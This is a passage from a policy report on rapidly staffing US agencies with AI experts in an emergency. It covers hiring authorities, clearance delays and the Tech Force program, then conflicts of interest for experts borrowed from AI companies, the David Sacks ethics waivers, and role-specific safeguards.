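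An IPA assignment can last up to two years and be extended once for up to two more. But the lending organization can end it at any time, and the government recommends, but does not require, 30 days' notice. During a widespread cyberattack, for example, a university that was also hit might want its security researchers back. One expert told the institute that academics can have trouble getting leave for such assignments even in ordinary times.

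For someone at an AI company, the expert and consultant appointment is the closest thing in current law to becoming a dollar-a-year man. The appointee gives up federal pay, and the company can keep paying their usual salary. The restrictions are tighter than the WPB's. The appointee can lead a project but cannot supervise federal employees or make final policy decisions, limits close to those Congress set for WOCs in 1955.

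The ban on doing the regular staff's work could make it harder for an agency to expand a small team of experts than to appoint its first. If an agency had nobody who could examine a dangerous model, it could appoint an expert to do it. If it already had three such people and needed ten, its lawyers might object that the other seven would be doing regular employees' work or filling a shortage. The institute warns that reviewers could narrow or even refuse an appointment for this reason.

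Agencies also have little practice with these appointments. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021, and its inspector general reported that it had no documented process for finding them. An agency without one would have to work out a procedure for a large intake during the emergency.

Schedule A is a list of job categories for which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has decided the usual examination of applicants is impractical. The most useful category for an emergency covers any "critical hiring need". It allows an appointment of 30 days, which the agency can extend once by another 30. It requires few steps, and the institute thinks an agency could use it within days or a couple of weeks. Other categories let professors serve up to 130 working days a year, or let people from industry join an exchange program for up to four years.

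The agency has to pay Schedule A employees itself, on the normal federal scale, and the employees cannot waive their pay. OPM can add Schedule A categories without asking Congress, so the executive branch could create one for AI emergencies at any time.

Special government employee (SGE) status is added to one of these appointments. Before the person starts, the agency has to estimate in good faith that the work will take no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. If it unexpectedly takes longer, the person stays an SGE for the rest of that period. An SGE can collect a federal salary and a company salary for the same day's work. The status makes government service more attractive, but it does not necessarily make hiring faster, because the agency's ethics office still has to examine the person's outside interests.

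Contracts vary most in speed. Under the normal rules, choosing a supplier can take up to two years. An agency can skip full competition if it has an "unusual and compelling urgency", and a losing bidder's protest then does not stop the work. It can also sign an open-ended contract in advance and place orders under it later. Each order takes a few weeks, or at most a month or two. FEMA has long prepared for disasters this way. The government already has large contracts for technology services, but the main one the institute examined is mostly for modernizing computer systems.

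During the pandemic, health and defense officials relied heavily on "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most procurement rules. Only some agencies can sign them. The Department of Commerce cannot, although it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing frontier models. These agreements are also meant for research and prototypes, so an agency that can sign them might still be unable to use one just to bring in experts.

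The strict ethics rules for government employees mostly do not apply to contractors, as Moncef Slaoui's case showed. Contractors can give advice and do technical work, such as containing a faulty model. But they may not make decisions for the government, and the agency is supposed to keep enough knowledgeable staff to judge their work and think of alternatives. An agency without its own AI experts can hire a contractor quickly but then have no good way to tell whether the contractor is right.

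### Security clearances

An expert who needs classified information must also get a security clearance. A Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbors and former employers. Even a person who already has a clearance may wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it.

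The clearance rules also keep some people out altogether. Only U.S. citizens can get a clearance, though there are limited ways of giving others access. In 2022, 59 percent of AI-related doctorates from American institutions went to noncitizens, according to a White House figure that the institute cites. Some agencies also tolerate almost no past drug use, while others ignore use that happened several years ago.

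Clearances can come through much faster when senior officials want them to. LawAI notes that political appointees have sometimes received theirs in weeks or even days. It also cites *Unit X*, Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff's 2024 book about the Pentagon's innovation unit, which describes the wait shrinking from months to days when staff knew that the head of their agency or the White House cared about a case. If these accounts are right, much of the normal wait is probably time in a queue. Moving five AI experts to the front would delay a few other people, but 500 experts with priority would have to wait for one another.

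Agencies can also grant an interim clearance after a first look at the paperwork, which can save several months. They do this unevenly, and some restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can't do much. LawAI suspects that officials overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied. Officials rarely get into trouble for refusing an interim clearance but might for granting one to the wrong person, so this caution will probably continue unless senior officials agree to take the blame.

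### The US Tech Force

The best evidence on hiring speed comes from the US Tech Force, which OPM launched on December 15, 2025. The program recruits mostly young software and data engineers for two-year jobs across the government. OPM wanted a first group of 1,000, and its director, Scott Kupor, said they might be in place by the end of March 2026.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | Launch |
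| February 2, 2026 | Applications close |
| March | Agencies receive the first two lists, with 554 candidates |
| April | A third list adds 163 |
| May | First recruit starts work, at OPM; by late May agencies have hired about 200, of whom 10 have started |
| June | About 60 at work |
| Mid-November | About 500 at work |

As Alder reported in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), Kupor said in November that Tech Force was "going really well". It had reached half its target in eleven months, while the original hope was to reach the full number in under four. Although it fell short of its target, the program was quite fast by the standards of the federal government, if slow by those of a technology company. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps, an earlier program for young technologists, had only 70 fellows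 in its 2024 class, according to LawAI.

It was also replacing only a small part of the technology staff the government had lost. More than 16,500 people in information technology jobs had left since President Trump returned to office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Five hundred recruits equal about 3 percent of that number.

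Kevin Hennecken, who runs the program, counted more than 10,000 applications, so a lack of applicants did not cause the delay. The pay was good for young engineers, at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with a starting salary of $86,000 for Digital Corps fellows in Washington. OPM tested and screened the applicants, then gave agencies shared lists to choose from. Each agency did its own hiring and paid the salaries from its own budget.

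Hennecken defends this division because it lets the program draw on every agency's budget and makes each agency responsible for the people it picks. It also required every agency's personnel office to learn how the program worked. Kupor said these offices were unused to hiring from a central list and confused about which rules applied, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). For example, they normally have to give priority to laid-off federal workers, but that rule did not apply to these jobs. He called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" and admitted that he was still learning how long it took.

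Other officials described delays inside their own departments. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had reworked its hiring process and was only beginning background checks on the people it had chosen in late May. Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, blamed competing demands on agency personnel offices and praised OPM. Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, said that even if Hennecken sent her 300 people, her personnel office might need a month to bring them on board, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.

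Pete Waterman directed FedRAMP, which sets security standards for the cloud services the government buys, and he wanted to hire people who had worked on such services in industry. In July 2026 he complained online that Tech Force had made his team offer jobs to all the veterans on its list before it could consider anyone else. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026) reported that his agency put him on leave and condemned the post.

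Jenny Mattingley, a former federal hiring official now at the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, told the news outlet Government Executive that agencies have some choice about how they apply the preference. They can test everyone's skills first and then favor the veterans who pass, as a program she had helped run did. So the preference probably restricts an agency much less than Waterman's experience suggests, if the personnel office knows how to use it. But the government was trying to hire unusually fast, and Mattingley warned that many personnel specialists had left in the administration's staff cuts.

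### The partner companies and their managers

Tech Force started with roughly 25 supporting companies, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*. MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* reported that the number rose to 37 in June 2026. It later passed 40. The companies include OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and xAI. They offer training and mentoring, nominate employees for temporary government jobs, and agree to consider recruits for work afterward.

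Hennecken writes in *Generating Alpha at OPM* that the companies see clear value in being able to hire the recruits when their government terms end. He argues that few young engineers want to commit to 40 years in government, so a program that helps them leave will attract more of them. He is probably right about recruitment. But the program then loses many of its people just as they have learned how an agency works, and OPM does not necessarily expect to keep them.

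Hennecken also writes that no previous initiative had tried to work with the private sector. He presumably means recent programs for hiring technologists, since the government had much earlier recruited Baruch, Knudsen and the members of Eisenhower's executive reserve from the private sector.

Tech Force most resembles the wartime arrangement in its use of experienced managers on loan from partner companies, who lead teams of younger recruits. Unlike dollar-a-year men, they take unpaid leave and receive a federal salary. They expect to return to their companies, and the Justice Department has agreed that they can keep company shares they have not yet fully earned.

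They have arrived even more slowly than the young engineers. In late May, Hennecken told FedScoop that at least 15 were in the pipeline and that OPM still had to find the right agency for them. Kupor said three or four were going through the paperwork. The first started at OPM around the first week of June, almost six months after the launch.

With so few managers, the delay could be partly bad luck. But it matters for AI expertise, because a senior researcher from a frontier AI company is more like these managers than like a recent graduate. The researcher and the managers all have company shares, a well-paid job to return to, and an employer that has to agree to the absence.

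### NASA Force and War Force

OPM has also started versions of the program for particular departments. NASA Force began in March 2026 and recruits engineers for the space program. War Force, which OPM and the Pentagon announced in June, seeks hundreds of young programmers for two-year jobs. Most recruits are meant to help carry out the Pentagon's AI strategy or meet other pressing technology needs, according to Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026). In November Kupor said he planned more of these efforts.

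A dedicated program probably makes recruiting easier, since an engineer who wants to work on spacecraft may have no interest in housing records. It does less to shorten the delays that follow, because a War Force recruit who needs a clearance will still have to wait for one.

NASA may also start sending its own employees to companies. Hennecken told FedScoop that NASA employees had visited companies such as Boeing and Blue Origin before, but as far as he knew only for a week or two at a time. The companies he spoke to wanted exchanges in both directions, and members of both parties in Congress have proposed an exchange program for NASA. Sending employees out would leave more knowledge with the government than borrowing company staff does, because the person who learned how the company works would return to a federal job, but it would not help in the first weeks of an emergency.

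### The people who test frontier models

Most Tech Force recruits are unlikely to test whether new AI models are dangerous. The program's listed projects include using AI in agencies, building applications and modernizing data. LawAI concluded that the program was aimed more at replacing old computer systems than at work like CAISI's. It suggested adding model testing to the list, partly because that work might attract better applicants.

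CAISI therefore depends on its own small staff. The Institute for Law & AI lists CAISI, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the national laboratories as the government's main pockets of AI expertise, but describes their teams as typically small, overextended and without the range of knowledge that a crisis might require. Responding to a cyberattack that used a stolen model, for example, would require people who understand the model, people who understand the networks under attack, and people who can trace how the model was stolen.

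The institute does not think permanent hiring alone can fix this. Paying hundreds of specialists close to industry salaries would be very expensive, and federal pay limits probably rule it out. People who left a frontier AI company two years ago may also know little about its newest models. These are good reasons to have a way of bringing in outsiders, but not to keep the permanent staff small, because permanent staff have to know which outsiders to call and whether to believe them.

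Britain started earlier and focused on this one task. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, with direct access to the Prime Minister. When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher in frontier AI.

Eleven weeks later, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce had a small research team, including Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge. Hogarth described the team as having 50 years of experience between them, which could mean ten people with five years each. The taskforce also hired outside organizations, including the group that later became METR, so it could begin work before it finished recruiting.

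In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It had about 30 technical staff by May 2024, nearly a year after Hogarth's appointment, and more than 100 in 2025. The British government got its first few experts within weeks, but it took about a year to build a team large enough to test several companies' models.

The institute recruited some of its senior people from the companies whose models it would test. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and both left their companies rather than joining on loan. The institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for its most senior technical jobs, which is high for the civil service but far below what a leading AI company might pay someone of Irving's experience. These hires show that at least some experts will give up a company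 salary for government work that interests them, a question the wartime record leaves open.

The pay was not very different from what Tech Force offered its young engineers, so it does not explain why Britain's first recruits arrived sooner. A more likely reason is that Hogarth needed only a handful of people, knew many of them already and had strong political support. The government was also preparing for an international AI summit at the start of November, so everyone had a deadline. Kupor had political support too, but he had to get 1,000 people through the personnel offices of many agencies. If the British taskforce had tried to hire 1,000 people that summer, it would probably have had much the same trouble.

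### Where the time goes

The clearest delay in the Tech Force figures comes after an agency has chosen someone. By late May, agencies had picked about 200 people, but only 10 were at work. The rest were waiting for background checks, paperwork or a start date. By contrast, OPM took about three months, including the winter holidays, to advertise the jobs, test thousands of applicants and send out its first lists.

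Some recruits probably chose to wait. Many were starting their careers, and students who accepted a job in April might not have been free until they graduated. The figures also do not separate background checks from the rest of the process. Choosing people was slow too, since the first three lists had 717 names and agencies had hired fewer than a third of that number by late May.

The delay arose because the agencies had the legal authority to hire people quickly but not the staff or the habits to do it. Tech Force used Schedule A, which has fewer required steps than the other appointments. A new hiring law for AI experts, which the Institute for Law & AI recommends, would help agencies borrow experts from companies on better terms, but by itself it would probably not save many weeks.

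In an AI emergency that involves classified information, the security clearance is by far the slowest step. Someone appointed in two weeks under the "critical hiring need" rule could still wait six months or more for a Top Secret clearance, and the 60-day appointment would expire first. A President could get a few people cleared in days by prioritizing them. A larger group would have to be cleared before the emergency, as members of the proposed AI reserve corps would be.

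A first Top Secret investigation costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 experts in advance would cost slightly more than $1 million, about what six Tech Force engineers earn in a year. Investigators' time is scarcer than the money, and the agency would have to keep its list of experts up to date as people changed jobs, which FEMA failed to do with the executive reserve.

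## What is different when the experts come from AI companies?

Even if a government learns to hire quickly, many of the AI experts it needs will come from companies whose models it has to test, buy or regulate. The dollar-a-year men raised a similar worry about conflicts of interest, but their work and pay were different enough that the wartime record is only a partial guide.

### How far the wartime comparison holds

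Most wartime executives helped to get goods made. A steel executive at the War Production Board (WPB) might help decide which mills should roll plate and who should get it, but he did not normally judge whether his own company's plate was good enough for a ship. A government might appoint an AI expert to make a similar judgment, such as whether their employer's newest model could help someone attack a power grid. This is the biggest weakness in the precedent. In 1942 the executive's company and the government both wanted more output, at least once the company had converted to war work, but an AI company wants its model to pass the government's tests.

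Testing has the advantage that a second team can repeat it. In that respect it is more like the Truman Committee's landing-boat case than the committee's inquiry into slow conversion. If a borrowed researcher reports that a model cannot do something dangerous, others with access to the model can try to prove the researcher wrong.

The small number of AI companies also weakens the precedent. Nelson could keep a glass executive away from glass and put him in charge of lumber. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and they compete directly, so an OpenAI researcher recused from reviewing OpenAI's models would be judging a rival's. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic during a confrontation that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively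 a licensing regime that could later extend to other companies. An adviser from Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to oppose the controls, and one from a competitor might have had a reason to support them.

The case for borrowing experts from companies is stronger for AI than it was for industry in 1941, because fewer outsiders have the knowledge the government needs. In 1941 the government could ask retired steelmen, engineers or professors how a rolling mill worked. Only a developer's staff, and perhaps a few outside testers, have used its unreleased models. But a borrowed researcher who sees a rival's unreleased model will still remember it after returning to their own company.

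Citizenship, a minor issue for the WPB, is a large one now because so many AI experts are noncitizens who cannot get clearances. An agency can reduce the problem by keeping as much of its testing unclassified as possible.

The United States also has no declared war to unite opinion about AI, but many of the dollar-a-year men joined the government in 1940, when the country was at peace and divided about the war in Europe. The closest precedent for AI is therefore the eighteen months before Pearl Harbor.

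A government can also lose experts it has already found because of political disagreement. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI, the federal testing office, but replaced him during onboarding. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, the White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, neither recusal nor selling his shares would have saved his job.

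His replacement, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July after three months.

### A hypothetical researcher with $4 million in shares

An invented example shows the difference in pay. A researcher at a private AI company holds $4 million in unvested shares, which the company will hand over only if the researcher stays long enough. The researcher joins the government for six months to evaluate the company's newest model.

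If the company's value changes by 1 percent, the researcher gains or loses $40,000. In 2025, an agency could pay an outside expert at most about $163,000 a year, or $81,500 for six months, so a 1 percent change is worth about half of the researcher's six-month government pay. If a bad test result delayed the model and cut the company's value by 10 percent, the researcher would lose $400,000, nearly five times that pay.

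Some dollar-a-year men owned a lot of stock in their companies and faced the same problem. But a man who lived mainly on a fixed company salary received the same amount whatever he decided about steel.

Six months is also about as long as the researcher could work full-time as a special government employee (SGE), because 26 five-day weeks come to 130 days. Under the ethics office's guidance, a day counts if the SGE is paid for it or does more than trivial work, as Senator Warren's office (2025) noted in a letter about another official. An agency that also expected weekend work could not honestly estimate 130 days for those six months.

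Recusal solves the conflict by taking the researcher off the job. Section 208 would very likely cover a test that could delay the release of an employer's model, even though the researcher's shares are unvested. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) sees a potential conflict from the day someone receives such shares, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The researcher might be able to test other companies' models, but only if ethics officials concluded that a rival's failure would not predictably help the researcher's own company.

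Divestment would be difficult. The researcher cannot sell shares that have not vested, and few people would give up $4 million for a job that pays $81,500. The company could let the shares vest early and buy them back. For a regular official this might break the ban on outside pay, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that special government employees are exempt. The company could then lawfully pay $4 million to the person about to evaluate its model, which would look worse than the original conflict. If the researcher were only on leave, a conflict would remain even after the buyback, because the employer's financial interests would still count as the researcher's own. To remove it, the researcher would have to resign with no arrangement to return.

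A waiver would let the researcher keep the shares and do the test. But the agency would have to decide that a $4 million interest was too small to be likely to affect the researcher's work. That would be hard to argue when the shares were most of the researcher's wealth.

Continued company pay is the easiest of the four to arrange, since a special government employee may draw both salaries. If the researcher's shares vest evenly over four years and the company lets vesting continue during the absence, another $500,000 worth will vest in six months. Although current law readily allows the company to keep paying the researcher, it makes it difficult for the researcher to evaluate the company's model.

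After returning to the company, the researcher could never represent it before the government on the same evaluation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers go further and tell staff that if they work on a matter as an SGE, they cannot work on it when they return. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this may be overcautious. If an AI company adopted the same policy, the researcher might be barred from their main project after returning.

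An agency could avoid most of these rules by hiring the researcher as a contractor, as the health department did with Moncef Slaoui, but it would also lose the protection the rules give. It would usually be better for government testers to question the researcher as a company employee, without appointing them, so that nobody would mistake the answers for neutral advice. This only works if the government already has testers who know what to ask.

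### The waivers for David Sacks

In 2025 the White House gave two waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist with far more money at stake than the imaginary researcher. President Trump had chosen him in December 2024 to advise on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served without pay as an SGE and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that he did not want to give up the firm or become a full-time official.

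The first waiver, dated March 5, 2025 and quoted by The Lever, let Sacks work on cryptocurrency matters "of general applicability". That means policy for the whole industry rather than decisions about one company. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. The White House acknowledged that his work could affect the investments he kept, but considered them too small a part of his wealth to influence him. His stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8 percent of his investments.

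This reasoning makes some sense, since $40,000 matters less to a billionaire than to a researcher. But it also lets the richest people keep the largest conflicts. An investor with about $105 million could hold the researcher's $4 million in shares and meet the same standard, because the shares would be only 3.8 percent of the investor's money.

The second waiver covered AI. When it appeared online in June, Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. That November, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025) found that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings classified 438 of those companies as software or hardware makers, although they promoted AI products or services and 41 had AI in their names.

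The White House replied that Sacks had sold, or started to sell, more than 99 percent of his holdings in companies that might raise a concern. It said he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the investment or got a waiver. His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said the job had cost him money. Sacks said OGE had found no conflicts among his firm's investments, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio.

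The White House and the Times could both be right. The Times counted companies, including many that the White House did not regard as a problem, while the 99 percent figure covered only the companies that the White House did regard as a problem. Sacks's public filings gave neither the value of his remaining AI stakes nor the dates of his sales, so outsiders could not calculate how much he might still gain.

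Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, Public Citizen called on Sacks to step down. Warren and seven other members of Congress asked how many days he had worked. If he had worked every business day from the inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit on July 25, 2025. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, but nobody published a count.

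Sacks was working on policies worth a great deal of money. In May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 AI chips, mostly made by Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. His spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited. The Times reported that in July he and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in the Oval Office for letting the company sell chips to China, and that Trump agreed before the meeting ended. In 1955 Congress had limited executives serving without compensation (WOCs) to an advisory role on policy matters. Sacks was only advising, but that limit offers little protection when the decision-maker accepts the advice immediately.

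Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told NPR that he worried less about Sacks's conflicts of interest than about his judgment. He thought Sacks cared about the industry's growth and ignored its dangers. Bannon was a political rival who opposed Sacks on AI, but his criticism was close to the Truman Committee's complaint about dollar-a-year men, and Sacks could not have resolved it by selling shares.

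Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He no longer needed a waiver, but he apparently kept his influence. Twelve of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks* (Kaloi, 2026) recounts the Journal's September report that White House officials had privately researched whether he could profit from blocking certain regulations. That same month, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. In November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) identified two senior Craft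 executives as directors of a pro-AI political group.

Lutnick also received a waiver in 2025, while he was transferring his stake in his family's companies to his children. It let him work on certain policies that might benefit the companies but not on specific deals involving them. A Times article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times* found no evidence that he had tried to steer business to his family.

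### How AI companies influence policy

AI companies can influence policy without having someone in the White House. For a 2024 paper on regulatory capture that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues the government takes up, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and seven described officials deferring to people in the industry because of their status. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how much any policy changed.

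*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is unusually prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies control most of the resources, and those companies know far more about it than regulators do. Officials who realize how little they know look for expert help, and much of it comes from the dominant companies.

Companies also influence the research that officials read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 17-author paper calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose five authors' ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and several startup founders. A reader in government might have taken the paper for independent academic advice.

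Officials from outside the industry may not be neutral either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because AI companies could capture it, perhaps without corruption. It adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and others, who would press a regulator for protection. A lawyer who had never worked for an AI company might still have a personal interest in a rule about AI legal advice.

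The best argument for borrowing company experts is that officials without frontier experience will depend on the companies anyway, as the government depended on Alcoa in 1940. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes how CAISI now works with the developers on security. An official who has built frontier models is more likely to notice when a company's answer leaves something out.

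Federal agencies also depend on these companies as suppliers. In August 2025 OpenAI offered agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for the same price, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. In *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*, Shadid (2025) argues that the companies expect to earn the money back once agencies have built their work around the products, as Palantir did after starting with small pilot projects. He concedes that the offers might be goodwill, or that the government might be using its size to get a bargain.

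The offers could be all of these at once. They also carry some of the risk that led to the 1884 ban on voluntary services, which is that the government will end up owing something in return. If an agency has reorganized its casework around one model and CAISI then finds that model dangerous, the agency's managers will have their own reasons to play down the finding.

A government that depends on AI companies has a good reason to hire people who understand them, but a weaker reason to let those people keep their shares. It can sometimes get the knowledge from people who no longer work for the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, hired senior staff who had left OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

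### Safeguards for different jobs

A single ethics rule for every borrowed expert would be too strict for some jobs and too weak for others. The table lists safeguards for each of five kinds of work.

| Role | Safeguard | Historical failure it answers | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Publish the adviser's employer and the size of their holdings on appointment; a salaried official decides | Truman had to press for information about OPM's executives; Slaoui's contract stayed secret for five months | A few days |
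| Testing | People without a stake choose the tests and judge the results; company staff answer questions | Officials relied on Alcoa's assurances; DOGE calculated its own savings | Little with a permanent team, months without one |
| Allocating | People without a stake set the limits; industry experts explain what is practical | Priority ratings exceeded the supply of materials; car production continued into 1942 | Days for a simple limit, months for a detailed system |
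| Contracting | Career buyers choose the supplier; borrowed experts only describe what the government needs | Suspicion of executives who cleared military contracts | Almost none if buyers are available |
| Rule-making | Nobody with company pay or shares drafts or approves the rule; companies give evidence in public | Executives' shared outlook may have delayed conversion | Weeks or months, unless a temporary order covers the gap |

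Advisers are the easiest people to borrow. Publishing the size of advisers' holdings would go further than the 1955 rules, which required only company names. It would also have settled much of the argument about Sacks, though some experts would refuse to serve on those terms. Disclosure doesn't correct a narrow outlook, so an agency should also hear from someone likely to disagree, which in an emergency might take one extra phone call.

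Testing needs stricter limits because an insider can influence the result without lying. The researcher in the example might know that the model gives dangerous answers only after very long conversations, and recommend testing only short ones. An ethics officer would not notice, but an experienced tester might. The government should therefore use the researcher's knowledge of the model but leave the choice of tests to its own staff or an independent group.

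Outside testers also need checking. *The Real AI Threat Isn’t the Machines. It’s Money, Power and Impunity* (2026), an opinion article from YAC News, alleges that three companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI safety accord helped design its rules and are building the body that would certify their auditors. If that is correct, the companies could influence the tests without lending anyone to the government. The government's own testers could also come under pressure if the government bought shares in AI companies. Trump was considering this in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

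In an AI emergency, allocating might mean deciding who gets scarce chips or access to a restricted model. Experts from the companies could say how many chips a job requires, but they should not divide the supply between their employers and their employers' competitors. A rough limit announced in two days would probably do more good than a precise one in two months, as long as companies could appeal. The government should also give the limit an expiry date, which the wartime priority ratings lacked.

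Separation has its best record for speed in contracting. When Nelson left military contracts to the armed services, he removed a step from the process. Agencies considering a $1 deal should also estimate the cost of switching suppliers in advance. That might take a few days, but agencies rarely need office software urgently.

Rule-making calls for the strictest limits, but the Sacks and Lutnick waivers were loosest on general policy. Such waivers rest on the assumption that a general rule spreads its effects over many companies, which was reasonable in 1942, when a single order could affect thousands of plants. But a rule about frontier models might affect only half a dozen companies, and it could be worth more to one of them than any contract.

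An agency can keep borrowed experts out of rule-making and still use what they know. Companies can submit evidence through public comments, where competitors and academics can challenge it. If a model is already causing harm and that process would take too long, an official paid by the government could hear from the companies' experts and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse after 60 or 90 days unless the agency had publicly justified a permanent rule.
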